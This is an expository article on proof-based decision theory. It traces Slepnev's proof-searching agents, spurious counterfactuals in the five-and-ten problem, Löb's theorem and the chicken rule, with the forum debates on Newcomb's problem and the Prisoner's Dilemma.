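PA would then be inconsistent. In Slepnev's words, the agent's choice would prove "the Peano axioms inconsistent or something". Assuming PA is consistent, the search can't find the second payoff in step 1.

A commenter under the post wrote the argument out line by line, but treated everything provable as if the agent had found it. With a length limit, the third step works only if the proof of the true theorem, the proof of the false payoff and the extra lines needed to combine them all fit under the limit. If N is 1,000,000 bits and the proof of the true theorem takes 5,000, the argument excludes a false payoff whose proof takes 900,000 bits, but not one whose proof takes 999,000, because the two proofs together would exceed the limit.

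A shorter argument avoids this gap by looking only at the action the agent takes. Suppose the agent returns action a because of the theorem "A()=a implies U()=u". Returning a makes the premise true, so U() must return u. This argument requires S to be consistent, but not necessarily sound. Both programs halt, so S proves their actual outputs. From A()=a and the theorem, S also proves U()=u, which would be a contradiction if U() returned any other value.

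The agent's actual payoff therefore equals the largest u in any theorem it has found. In Newcomb's problem it has found "A()=1 implies U()=1000000", so its payoff is at least 1,000,000. If it had taken both boxes, it would have received only 1,000, so it must have taken one box. More generally, the agent cannot choose a worse action once it has found the theorem for the best one.

Taking the maximum is essential here too. The exhaustive search only ensures that the best action's theorem is in the collection, so N just has to exceed the length of that theorem's proof. The collection may still contain false payoffs for other actions, but they can't exceed the true payoff, so "A()=2 implies U()=5" would do no harm if it were found just below the limit.

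Slepnev's longer argument is still useful because it explains why the agent's beliefs about the rejected action normally make sense. The shorter argument would allow the agent to believe that taking both boxes implies a payoff of 5, as long as it takes one box. A commenter made a similar point about a search that finds a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The argument shows that the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but it doesn't show that the agent would have received 5 for action 1, except in the sense that a proof of this exists.

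If N is too small, the guarantee holds but the agent can still get a low payoff. Suppose the proof for action 1 is slightly longer than the proof for action 2, and N lies between the two. The agent then finds only "A()=2 implies U()=1000", takes both boxes and gets 1,000, the largest payoff in its collection. Slepnev calls the limit a "magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, because one can't derive it from the world program alone. No general formula can compute a sufficient limit for every sentence, since it would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

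The guarantee also doesn't imply that the agent does as well as other programs. U() could inspect the source code of A() and return 0 whenever it finds this particular agent. The agent would then prove that both actions imply 0, and get 0, while a program with different code might get 1,000,000. Slepnev accepted this in the discussion, and said that no agent can do well in every world if worlds may penalize it specifically or measure how long it thinks. He had in mind a "fair" class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on the action. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides.

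Both arguments apply to an agent that collects theorems and compares them at the end. An agent that acts on the first suitable proof it finds, or on a proof it receives from elsewhere, can make serious mistakes. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, again posting as cousin_it, described his earlier proof searchers as "well-behaved by construction" and warned that others are not.

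### Why the agent can't predict itself

The shorter argument shows in a few sentences that A() returns 1. Because the agent considers every proof up to an enormous length, it might seem able to find this one too. With a proof of "A()=1", it could refute "A()=2" and so prove any payoff for action 2. A commenter under Slepnev's post asked why this doesn't happen, and worked out the answer shortly afterwards.

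To predict its own action, the agent would have to prove two things. The first is that its search finds "A()=1 implies U()=1000000". This is easy, because the proof exists and S can check it. The second is that the search finds no theorem saying that action 2 yields 1,000,000 or more. The argument above derived this from the consistency of S, which S can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So S can't rule out a contradiction, and with it a proof that taking both boxes yields 2,000,000.

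This claim about the search concerns only finitely many strings, so S can also prove it without assuming consistency, by checking each one. That proof would be exponentially longer than N. When a similar question came up under *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev acknowledged the long proof but thought it very unlikely that a short one exists.

Sawin's argument about an agent that proves its own action also applies here. It shows that if S is consistent, S has no proof of "A()=1" or "A()=2" that is at least a few lines shorter than the limit.

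An observer who assumes that PA is consistent doesn't have this difficulty, because "A()=1" has a short proof in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". Giving the agent this stronger theory wouldn't help it predict itself, however. It would then search for proofs in the stronger theory, and predicting its output would require the assumption that this theory is consistent, which the theory can't prove either.

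These agents face the same obstacle when they reason about each other. Slepnev warns in the post that an agent will "fail miserably" if it tries to analyse another agent the way it analyses itself. In the comments, a reader tried to show that two such agents would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. The reader assumed that if one agent proves "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2", it will cooperate. This is true if its theory is consistent, but the other agent can't prove it, because it can't rule out that the first agent will also prove "if I defect, I get 42". In the symmetric game between exact copies, U() calls the same program for both moves, so neither copy has to predict what the other will prove.

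### The cost of the search

According to Slepnev's post, one could write the agent today in any ordinary programming language. Running it is harder, because each extra bit in the length limit doubles the number of strings to check.

The 2010 figures come from the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, whose program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it and its opponent return the same value. Slepnev guessed that the proof would have a length of about 10,000, which means trying 2^10000 candidates, a number with 3,011 digits. According to estimates in a reply, a search could manage a limit of about 50 on a home computer and 100 on a worldwide network of computers. A computer the size of the universe, performing one operation per bit in every Planck time (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds), might reach 500. All of these figures are guesses, but the gap between 500 and 10,000 is so large that better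 estimates would be unlikely to make the search feasible.

The Newcomb agent is no more likely to find the proof it needs. Written out in full, the sentence "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" contains the code of both programs. At eight bits per character, a 300-character program is 2,400 bits long, so the sentence alone would exceed the limit of the universe-sized computer. A more compact notation would shorten the sentence, but the proof would still have to go through the code of U() in formal steps.

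Slepnev suggested that the program in the earlier post could try shortcuts first and run the full search only if they failed. The reply was that more complicated code may need longer proofs, and that no real computer could complete the full search. Slepnev answered that the opponent would only have to prove that the program either returns 1 or moves on to the full search, not that the shortcuts work.

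Shortcuts help the Newcomb agent less than they help the earlier program, which looks for a single theorem and can stop once it finds it. The Newcomb agent may find one theorem for each action within a second, but a theorem with a higher payoff may remain unfound. As written, it checks every string up to the limit, so an easy problem takes about as long as a hard one.

When a reader pointed out that the program couldn't handle even a toy problem like Newcomb's, Slepnev agreed that it was "all completely impractical". He had meant the program to show that an agent can know its own code perfectly and still consider what follows from actions it won't take. The reader hoped the theory could still guide the search for practical methods. Slepnev suggested a "listener", a program that accepts proofs from outside, for instance by reading books on game theory. He thought this might be closer to reality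 than a program that has to find every proof itself.

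## Valid proofs that lead the agent to the worse action

A listener that accepts proofs from outside can check every line before it acts. This doesn't make it safe, because a valid proof of a true statement can still lead an agent to the worse of two actions. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If A() returns 5 or 10 for the bill it takes, the world program needs only one instruction:

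```
def U():
    return A()
```

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a sensible-looking proof searcher that takes the 5 instead of the 10 because it has proved that taking the 10 would pay 0.

### True, provable and misleading

The statement "A()=10 implies U()=0" is a spurious counterfactual, a provable implication that holds only because the agent doesn't take the action in its premise. If A() returns 5, the statement is true only because its premise is false.

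If A() returns 5, the statement "A()=5 implies U()=0" is false, and a consistent theory can't prove it because the theory also proves "A()=5" and "U()=5". The agent is therefore right about the action it takes and wrong only about the one it rejects. The proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" is valid, since each line follows from the earlier ones, and a proof checker would accept it. It reaches its conclusion by showing that A() does not return 10, whereas the natural proof of "A()=10 implies U()=10" assumes that A() returns 10 and follows the code of U() from there.

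The reference entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* reserves the term for evaluations that are too low, which are the ones that do harm. If the agent had proved that the 10 would pay 1,000, it would have taken the 10 and received 10, and its theory would be inconsistent. A proof that the 10 pays 0 leads the agent not to take the 10, which helps keep the proof's premise, that the agent takes the 10, false. Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable because the agent can't correct it by learning or thinking more.

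Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, in a comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The comment describes a probability module that is confident in two implications. Both turn out to be true, yet the agent gets 5 instead of 1,000. Fallenstein called such a module "evil", but didn't think Slepnev's exhaustive proof search had the same problem, except in worlds too complicated for its limit on proof length. Slepnev's agent finishes its search before it compares payoffs, but other agents stop sooner.

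### How the agent comes to prove that it takes the 5

Patrick LaVictoire, who posted on LessWrong as orthonormal, compared two chains of proofs in *Decision Theories* (2012). In his game, output a pays $1 and output b pays $10. We would like the agent to prove that a implies 1 and b implies 10, and then output b. But it is just as consistent for the agent to prove that it outputs a, then prove that a implies 1 and b implies 0, and then output a. Löb's theorem can let the agent prove that it outputs a without assuming it, even though the second chain seems to start from its own conclusion.

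Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the derivation for the five-and-ten problem. Take an agent that tests the possible payoffs of each action one at a time, keeps the first one it can prove, and then compares the two results. For action 5 it tests the payoff 5 first, and for action 10 it tests 0 first. Assume also that it has a halting oracle, so that it never misses a proof for lack of time. With PA as the theory S, each of these lines is then a theorem of S:

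1. A()=5 implies U()=5. (This follows from the code of U().)
2. S proves line 1.
3. (\*) The agent finds the proof of line 1, and records the payoff 5 for action 5.
4. If S proves "A()=5", then S proves "A() is not 10".
5. If S proves "A()=5", then S proves "A()=10 implies U()=0".
6. (\*) If S proves "A()=5", then the agent finds the proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0", and records the payoff 0 for action 10.
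7. If S proves "A()=5", then A()=5, because the agent compares 5 with 0.
8. A()=5, by Löb's theorem.

Since S is sound, the agent takes the 5. Line 8 also makes the result of lines 4 to 6 unconditional, so S proves that action 10 implies a payoff of 0. The agent records this payoff and stops testing action 10. S also proves that action 10 implies a payoff of 10, but the agent never looks for that proof.

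Both starred lines infer that the agent finds and uses a proof because one exists, but this inference requires knowing the search order. In line 3, the agent must not first record a different payoff for action 5. In line 6, it must reach the spurious payoff of 0 for action 10 before the natural payoff of 10. If we change only the order for action 10, so that the agent tests a payoff of 10 first, it finds the natural proof at once and takes the 10.

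The starred steps can't be available to every agent. If they were, swapping the two actions would give a proof of "A()=10" in the same way, and PA would be inconsistent. For Slepnev's 2010 agent, the derivation fails at line 7, because Sawin's argument shows that a short proof of "A()=5" would make that agent take the 10. Benson-Tilsen has a general theorem on which search orders mislead this kind of agent.

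### The same mistake with a time limit

The agent in *Embedded Agency* needs no oracle:

```
def A():
    for a limited time, search for proofs of
        "(A()=5 implies U()=x) and (A()=10 implies U()=y)"
        with x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the 10 by default if it finds no proof that favours the 5, but a valid proof can lead it to take the 5. Let P be the sentence "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". If P has a proof and the agent has time to find it, the agent returns 5. P is then true, because U() returns 5 and A()=10 is false. This reasoning can be carried out in the agent's theory, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves P, and the agent takes the 5.

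Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and that proof might be too long for the agent's search to find. A bounded version of the theorem closes this gap. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states this version, following earlier work by Andrew Critch. Roughly, suppose a theory can prove that a statement about a program with proof limit k is true if the statement has a proof within that limit. Then such a proof exists for every sufficiently large k. The paper applies the theorem to two copies of a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Each copy finds such a proof, so both cooperate.

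The self-fulfilling proof helps both players in that game, but in the five-and-ten problem it leaves the agent 5 worse off. A longer search also makes the agent do worse. It takes the 10 by default if it runs out of time before finding a proof of P, but always takes the 5 if it has enough time to find one.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a version of the example in which the agent acts only if it proves P. It argues that such an agent isn't trying to maximise utility, because its programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary statement. The objection partly applies to the program above too, since only proofs that favour the 5 affect it. Demski and Garrabrant say that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default. But Benson-Tilsen's agent looks for a payoff for each action and takes the action with the larger one. The order in which it tests payoffs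 misleads it, and a programmer could easily choose that order without thinking about decision theory.

### Slepnev's helper program

LaVictoire feared that an opponent could exploit the flaw. His post imagines a tournament of programs that can read each other's code. Someone who knew an agent's code in advance might write an opponent that leads the agent to spurious counterfactuals about every move except the one that suits the opponent. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both defect and a lone cooperator gets 0. To defect while the agent cooperates, the opponent would have to get the agent to prove that it would get less than 0 by defecting.

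Nesov doubted in the comments that this was possible. An opponent can lengthen the natural proofs by making its own behaviour hard to analyse, but he expected this to lengthen the spurious proofs too. LaVictoire agreed that he was speculating. He had in mind an inference module that explores the most promising lines of proof first, as a chess program does with moves. The opponent would put a sentence like Henkin's in its code, together with the ingredients for proving it, where the module would soon find them. He had no strong intuition about how to fool a search through all proofs up to a given length.

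Nesov then asked about a simpler agent, which starts by checking any proof someone gives it. A proof about what the agent does after reading that proof seemed to need to quote its own full text, which would make it longer than itself. Nesov thought "some quining trick" might solve this. Slepnev soon found one and posted it in March 2012 under the username cousin_it.

His solution is to let the proof refer to a short program Q() that generates it:

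```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is valid and recommends some action a:
        return a
    solve the problem in some other way
```

A() now takes an input, but A(Q()) is still a program without one. A proof must also show more than in 2010. To recommend action a, it must show that the agent gets some amount u if it takes a, and at most u if it does anything else.

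Let X be the statement that if A(Q()) returns 1, then U() returns 5, and if A(Q()) returns anything else, then U() returns at most 5. X recommends action 1 with a payoff of 5. Q() tries all possible proofs in turn until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. X and Q() refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

Suppose S proves X. Then Q() eventually finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it, finds it valid and returns 1. U() returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false. This all follows from the code of the three programs, so S proves "if S proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, S proves X. So Q() does find a proof, and the agent takes action 1 without reaching its own method of solving the problem. It gets 5, although action 2 would have given it 10.

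One reader asked whether a system that proves X must be unsound, then withdrew the comment after seeing that the agent makes the second half of X true by returning 1.

The argument doesn't depend on the payoff being 5. If a third action paid −1,000, a helper could look for a proof that action 3 implies −1,000 and that any other action implies at most −1,000. By the same reasoning, it would find one, and the agent would take action 3. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. This is a problem for the listener he had suggested in 2010.

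Nesov traced the danger to two features of the set-up. The first, which he called "motivated skepticism", is that Q() skips natural proofs and stops only when it finds the spurious one. The second is that the agent acts on whatever Q() finds. Together, these features make X true if X is provable, which is the condition Löb's theorem needs. Without the second feature, Q() might search forever.

As written, Q() takes exponential time because it tries every string. Slepnev first tried to make it construct the proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem, but failed. A reader called gRR replied with a three-part sketch of such a program, but nobody in the discussion worked it out in full.

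### Being misled by accident

No one would install Q() on purpose, but Slepnev pointed out that an ordinary proof searcher could end up behaving like it. If U() performs a long and complicated computation in its second branch before returning 10, the natural proof that action 2 is best becomes longer because it has to cover that computation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it shows that the agent returns 1, and so doesn't depend on what happens in the other branch.

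Now suppose that, to save time, the designer has the searcher start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, beginning with action 1. While it looks only for a recommendation of action 1, it is doing the same thing as Q(), and it may well find the same kind of proof.

Slepnev also changed the payoff at the end of the long computation from 10 to 0. Action 1 is now the better choice, and the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof. It then gets 5, as it should, but for a reason unrelated to the other branch. Its payoff in this version would not reveal the flaw, although the same search could lead it to get 5 instead of 10 in the other version.

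Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about an agent that searches for short proofs first and accepts any proof about the utility of its actions. In the plain five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the 10 because the natural proofs are very easy. They write that replacing the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to predict will make the shortest proof spurious. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey and doesn't prove this claim, which had turned out to be hard to prove in 2012.

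LaVictoire had asked about almost the same case under Slepnev's post. He wanted to know whether someone could write U() so that an agent that goes through proofs by length and acts on the first recommendation it finds would find a particular spurious proof first. He also asked whether a world program could fool an agent with a halting oracle. Slepnev answered that he didn't know. Q() looks for a single statement, but this agent might find a recommendation of another action first. "If S proves X, then X" is then no longer obvious from the code, and Löb's theorem needs it as a premise.

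gRR made several attempts at such a world. In one of them, U() itself searches for a proof that action 1 implies 5 and that anything else implies at most 5. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else. Only if the search fails does action 2 pay 10. But the search always succeeds, by Löb's theorem, because finding the proof makes the statement true whatever the agent does. Action 2 therefore never pays 10, and an agent that takes action 1 has made no mistake. gRR saw the problem and gave this version up.

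LaVictoire's post nevertheless credits gRR with proving that a malicious game can fool an agent whose inference module is good. In another attempt under Slepnev's post, U() uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent to search for a proof that the agent takes action 1. The argument depends on a true recommendation of action 1 ruling out a true recommendation of any other action. Slepnev questioned this step, and it is wrong. If A() returns 1 and U() returns 5, then the recommendation of action 2, "A()=2 implies U()=6, and A()≠2 implies U()≤6", is also true. Such a world might still fool the agent, but this argument doesn't prove it.

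### Simple repairs

LaVictoire explains that forbidding the agent to prove statements about its own action doesn't prevent spurious counterfactuals. The agent could prove a harmless-looking statement about numbers that, under some coding, describes its own inference module, and the spurious counterfactuals would follow from it. No program can recognise every possible coding of itself.

He also considered having the agent prove only how its opponent would respond to each move, and then look up the payoffs in a table. He couldn't see how to exploit this agent in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But someone has to supply the table, because the agent can't safely work out the payoffs from the game's code. The agent could also still find spurious counterfactuals about the responses, and then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or defect against a copy of itself.

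Another option is to treat the agent's output as an unknown and ignore the code that produces it. Benson-Tilsen notes that one could prove, for each action, what utility results when an arbitrary program takes it. This gives the right utilities in worlds where utility depends only on the action. The reason to study "A()=a implies U()=u" instead is to understand agents that can deduce that another program is a copy of themselves, which requires knowing their own code.

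Some readers hoped that a little randomness would help, since an agent that might do anything can't prove that it won't take the 10. Slepnev replied that randomness creates a problem when the agent has a copy. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent and the predictor's copy of it each have a small, independent chance of acting at random. When the agent takes both boxes by accident, the copy usually doesn't, so these accidents make taking both boxes look better by 1,000. If the two share one source of randomness, the problem statement already specifies where the agent's copy is.

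Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. Their example is an agent that is confident it will go left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Regardless of what is on the right, the agent expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be insane, so it always goes left.

Nesov's own fix, the chicken rule, lets the agent reason freely about itself but requires it to immediately take any action it proves it won't take.

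## The halting-oracle agent and the rule of doing what is proved impossible

The chicken rule is named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. An agent that follows the rule threatens to make its theory S false by doing whatever S proves it won't do. If S is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to carry out the threat.

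Nesov first stated the rule explicitly in April 2011, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". At the time, he and others were looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle finds the moral arguments its designer intended. In December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result for that agent. Slepnev wrote up the combination a few days later in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

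### Why the proof limit had to go

The world program does not specify how large the length limit N of Slepnev's 2010 agent has to be. That would be tolerable in engineering, but Slepnev wanted a mathematical definition of a good decision, and such a definition should not depend on an arbitrary number. With this agent, the answer is one box for a large N and two boxes for a smaller one.

Deleting the limit doesn't work. An ordinary program would search forever without comparing payoffs, and if it stopped at the first proof for each action, that proof might be spurious. A 2013 forum discussion showed that even a stronger oracle that could survey all theorems at once wouldn't help. Suppose the agent considers every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least u" and returns the action with the highest u, or an error if there is no highest u. If S proves that the agent returns an error,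 then S proves that it takes none of the actions, so every such implication is provable. There is then no highest u, and the agent does return an error. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent returns an error, and therefore the agent returns one.

Another approach would be to distinguish sensible implications from silly ones. A commenter suggested calling "P implies Q" silly if its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about that. The chicken rule makes the distinction unnecessary, because it leaves at most one provable payoff for each action.

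### What the oracle does

The agent uses its halting oracle only to test provability. To find out whether S proves P, it writes a program that goes through all proofs in S and halts if it finds a proof of P, then asks the oracle whether the program halts.

Conversely, an oracle for provability in PA can decide whether a program T halts, as Slepnev (2011) explains in *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*. If PA proves that T halts, then T halts, because PA is sound. If PA doesn't prove it, T runs forever, because PA can prove that a program halts whenever it does. The two oracles are therefore equally powerful, and either can also determine what stronger theories such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, prove. The argument fails for an unsound theory such as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", because that theory proves that some programs halt when they actually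 run forever.

Some readers of the December post suspected that the agent's design was circular, since no halting oracle can answer every question about programs that call it. The agent asks the oracle only about proof-listing programs, which never call the oracle themselves. But the statements those programs look for are about A() and U(), which do call it, so S needs some axioms about the oracle. Slepnev thought it would be enough for the axioms to state that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that fully defining the oracle within S would do no harm.

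The oracle also changes what S can prove about the agent. PA proves the output of any ordinary program that halts, but the new agent's run depends on the oracle's answers. If the oracle answers "yes, S proves P", S can prove that answer correct by producing the proof of P, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S can't prove a "no" answer correct.

### The agent and its two lemmas

For two actions, the whole agent looks like this:

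```
def A():
    # Step 1: the chicken rule
    for a in (1, 2):
        if S proves "A() is not a":
            return a
    # Step 2: a payoff for every action
    for a in (1, 2):
        if S proves "A()=a implies U()=u" for some number u:
            payoff[a] = the first such u that the search finds
        else:
            stop with an error
    # Step 3: the better action
    return the a with the highest payoff[a]
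```

In step 2, the agent first asks the oracle whether a search through all numbers u would ever succeed, and starts the search only if the answer is yes, so it never gets stuck. If the answer is no, Slepnev instructs the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

In Newcomb's problem this agent takes one box. The proof consists of two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". Both follow from the code of U(), as they did for the 2010 agent. The proof uses no fact about A() except that both calls return the same value.

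**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". Together with Lemma 1, this would refute "A()=1", since U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000. The agent would then find a refuted action in step 1 and take it, so S would have proved something false. The same argument covers any other wrong payoff for either action.

So the agent finds nothing in step 1, finds exactly one payoff for each action in step 2, and returns 1 in step 3. The order in which it tries values of u doesn't matter, because only one value for each action has a proof.

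The chicken rule also blocks the derivation that misleads an agent in the five-and-ten problem. That derivation applied Löb's theorem to the premise "if S proves A()=5, then A()=5". Under the rule, a proof of "A()=5" would also give a proof of "A()≠10", and the agent would then take the 10 in step 1 unless it had already found a proof of "A()≠5". The premise is therefore no longer available, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

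One reader asked what purpose the agent served, since a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that his agent works unchanged for many different world programs.

### From "inconsistent" to "unsound"

The post originally said that taking a refuted action would make S inconsistent. A reader called Misha objected, and Slepnev changed the word to "unsound". To be inconsistent, S would have to prove both "A()=1" and "A() is not 1". But the agent can return 1 without S proving that it does. If the agent tests action 2 before action 1, S would have to prove that the test of action 2 failed, meaning that S doesn't prove "A() is not 2", and a consistent S can't prove this.

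The 2010 agent needed only a consistent theory, because S could always prove what the agent did. The oracle agent needs more than consistency, and how much more depends on the order of the tests in step 1. Readers discovered this in the comments while working out how the agent would play against opponents that aren't copies of it. The arguments assume that S contains a correct description of the oracle. Suppose the agent tests action 1 first, as in the code above, and S proves "A() is not 1".

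1. S can check this proof, so it also proves that the proof exists.
2. S can read in the agent's code that such a proof makes A() return 1. It therefore proves "A()=1".
3. S has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

Slepnev, who found this argument, expected it to extend to the remaining actions. A commenter who tried could prove only a weaker result for action 2. Suppose S proves "A() is not 2".

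1. Again, S proves that this proof exists.
2. The agent acts on it only if S has not refuted action 1, which the agent tests earlier.
3. S can carry out the argument about action 1 for itself. It therefore proves "if S is consistent, then S does not refute action 1", and from this "if S is consistent, then A()=2".
4. Since S also proves "A() is not 2", it proves "S is inconsistent".

The last line need not be a contradiction. S may be perfectly consistent and merely have a false theorem about what it can prove.

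One theory of this kind that triggers the rule is S, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". S proves that S is inconsistent, so it proves that S proves everything, including "A() is not 1". From this and the agent's code, S proves that A() returns 1, and hence that A() is not 2. Since S is in fact consistent, it doesn't prove "A() is not 1", so the agent moves on to action 2, finds the proof of "A() is not 2" and returns 2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000 without comparing payoffs, and it would take the second action however bad the outcome.

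The correction from "inconsistent" to "unsound" therefore matters, though an uncomputable agent has limited practical relevance. For two actions, S doesn't need to be fully sound; it is enough that S doesn't prove its own inconsistency.

Soundness also explains how anyone can know that the agent takes one box. S can't prove Lemma 2, which says that certain proofs don't exist, but if S is PA, one can carry out the argument in a stronger theory such as ZFC. The agent responds only to proofs in S, so a proof in ZFC doesn't change what it does. One reader overlooked this difference and argued that no sound system could prove both "A()=1" and Lemma 1, because a system that proves "A()=1" refutes action 2, and the agent would respond by taking action 2.

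### The proofs written out

Slepnev's proofs take a few lines each and treat the oracle informally. In February 2012, Nisan supplied a version without an oracle or a program, in which every step is a statement of arithmetic. "PA proves P" is itself a sentence about numbers, so a formula can define the agent's choice directly in terms of what PA proves. No computer could evaluate the formula in general, and PA can't prove which value it takes.

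Nisan's agent chooses between C and D. If PA proves that the agent won't choose D, it chooses D. Failing that, if PA proves that the agent won't choose C, it chooses C. If neither test succeeds, it chooses C if PA proves that C yields some amount a and D yields some smaller amount b, and otherwise it chooses D. One reader declared the work wrong because the definition uses the numbers a and b inside a quoted sentence, where PA's language cannot refer to them. Nisan replied that this was shorthand for a function that writes the numerals into the sentence's code.

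When C yields a fixed amount a and D yields b, the agent chooses C exactly when a is greater than b. The proof assumes that PA stays consistent when we add the axiom "PA is consistent", or equivalently, that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency.

The more interesting proof concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who use the same formula. Both get 1 if they cooperate (C) and 0 if they defect (D), while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. To find that cooperating pays 1 and defecting pays 0, PA has to prove that the players' choices match, even though it can't prove what either choice is. It does so by going through three cases:

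- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so both players choose D in their first test.
- If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, both choose C in their second test.
- Otherwise the rule doesn't fire for either player. Suppose one of them chooses C because PA proves that C pays more. Cooperating can pay only 1 or −1 and defecting only 0 or 2, so the proof must say that C pays 1 and D pays 0. That amounts to a proof that the choices match, and it gives the other player the same reason to choose C.

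The choices match in every case, so PA proves that they match. Both players therefore have the proof they need, and both cooperate.

Nisan's first proof of this result used Löb's theorem. Slepnev commented that a properly defined agent shouldn't need the theorem, and guessed that the need came from treating C and D differently. Nisan later found the proof by cases without changing the agent. But because the agent falls back on D, it might have cooperated only when cooperation was labeled C. Nisan swapped the labels and at first could only conjecture that the players would still cooperate, but eventually proved it.

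### Optimal according to S

Slepnev saw the main gain as a clean notion of optimality. If S proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest one, with no reference to a length limit or order of search. The argument of Lemma 2 works for any world program, so a sound S never proves two different payoffs for the same action. The agent receives the payoff that S proves for the action it takes.

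This optimality is relative to S. A stronger theory may prove a payoff where PA proves none, so an agent that uses it may be able to choose an action in cases where the PA agent stops with an error. Like the 2010 guarantee, this result does not establish whether a program with different code would have earned more. Slepnev suggested that the worlds in which S proves a payoff for every action roughly correspond to "fair" problems like Newcomb's. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this, and it is easy to write a world program that makes the agent break down.

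Step 3 requires the agent to tell which of two payoffs is higher. This is easy for whole numbers or fractions. But *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a forum post from January 2012, points out that real numbers have no standard written form, and that even an oracle can't always decide whether two descriptions refer to the same real number. The post proposes going back to a time limit and looking for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least u", with u a fraction. A reply noted that the oracle had been introduced to remove such a limit. Another suggestion was to keep the chicken rule and prove ever tighter upper and lower bounds on each payoff until the ranges no longer overlap, which works as long as no two payoffs are equal. Without the chicken rule, a spurious proof could assign one-boxing the range from 0 to 0.

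### Two agents that test their actions in different orders

In March 2013, a forum user called Karl showed that the order of the tests in step 1 can determine whether the agent is able to act at all, even though a sound S refutes none of the actions.

Karl's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two oracle agents that differ only in which action they test first, D or C. Either agent would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. When the two different agents meet, we can reason again in the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent". This theory implies that PA proves everything, so each agent takes whichever action it tests first. The D-first agent defects and gets 5, and the C-first agent cooperates and gets 0.

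This limits what PA can prove, even though none of it actually happens. The extended theory proves everything PA proves, and it is consistent if PA is. PA therefore can't prove that the D-first agent gets anything other than 5 by defecting, or that the C-first agent gets anything other than 0 by cooperating.

An agent that expects 0 from cooperating has no reason to cooperate, so the C-first agent either defects or breaks down. Suppose the D-first agent finds a proof that defecting yields 5. If it also found a payoff for cooperating, that payoff would be lower, so it would defect and have to receive 5. But it can receive 5 only if its opponent cooperates, which the opponent won't do. So the D-first agent never gets through step 2, and it breaks down.

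The same reasoning applies to any world. For the action an agent tests first, PA can prove only the payoff that the world would return if PA were inconsistent. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because both calls to A() run the same tests in the same order and would agree even if PA were inconsistent. It becomes a problem when the world contains a slightly different version of the agent. One reader asked whether the agent could instead list all the theorems of PA and take the first action it finds refuted. Two agents that list the theorems in different orders would have the same problem, unless PA can prove that they find matching refutations first.

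Slepnev had claimed only that his result carried over to games between identical agents, so Karl's example doesn't contradict it. But agents can fall outside that claim just by testing their actions in different orders. The December post doesn't specify an order, so two programmers who both implemented it faithfully could produce agents that break down when they play each other.

### Consistent theories of actions not taken

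In the comments on the December post, Nesov suggested that the chicken rule might solve an old problem about counterfactuals, since it produces a coherent theory for each action from any theory that is true of the actual world. The rule ensures that S doesn't refute "A()=2" or the corresponding statement for any other action, so any one of these statements can be added to S as an axiom without causing a contradiction. For an agent that takes one box, S plus "A()=2" is a consistent theory of taking both, and it implies that U() returns 1,000.

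He soon thought less of it. One can get the same effect by replacing A() in the world program with a program that always returns the same action, though S can't determine which. S then can't refute any action, so no special rule is necessary. But making the replacement requires finding every place where the world depends on A(), which was the problem to be solved, and someone who can already do that doesn't need the consistent theories.

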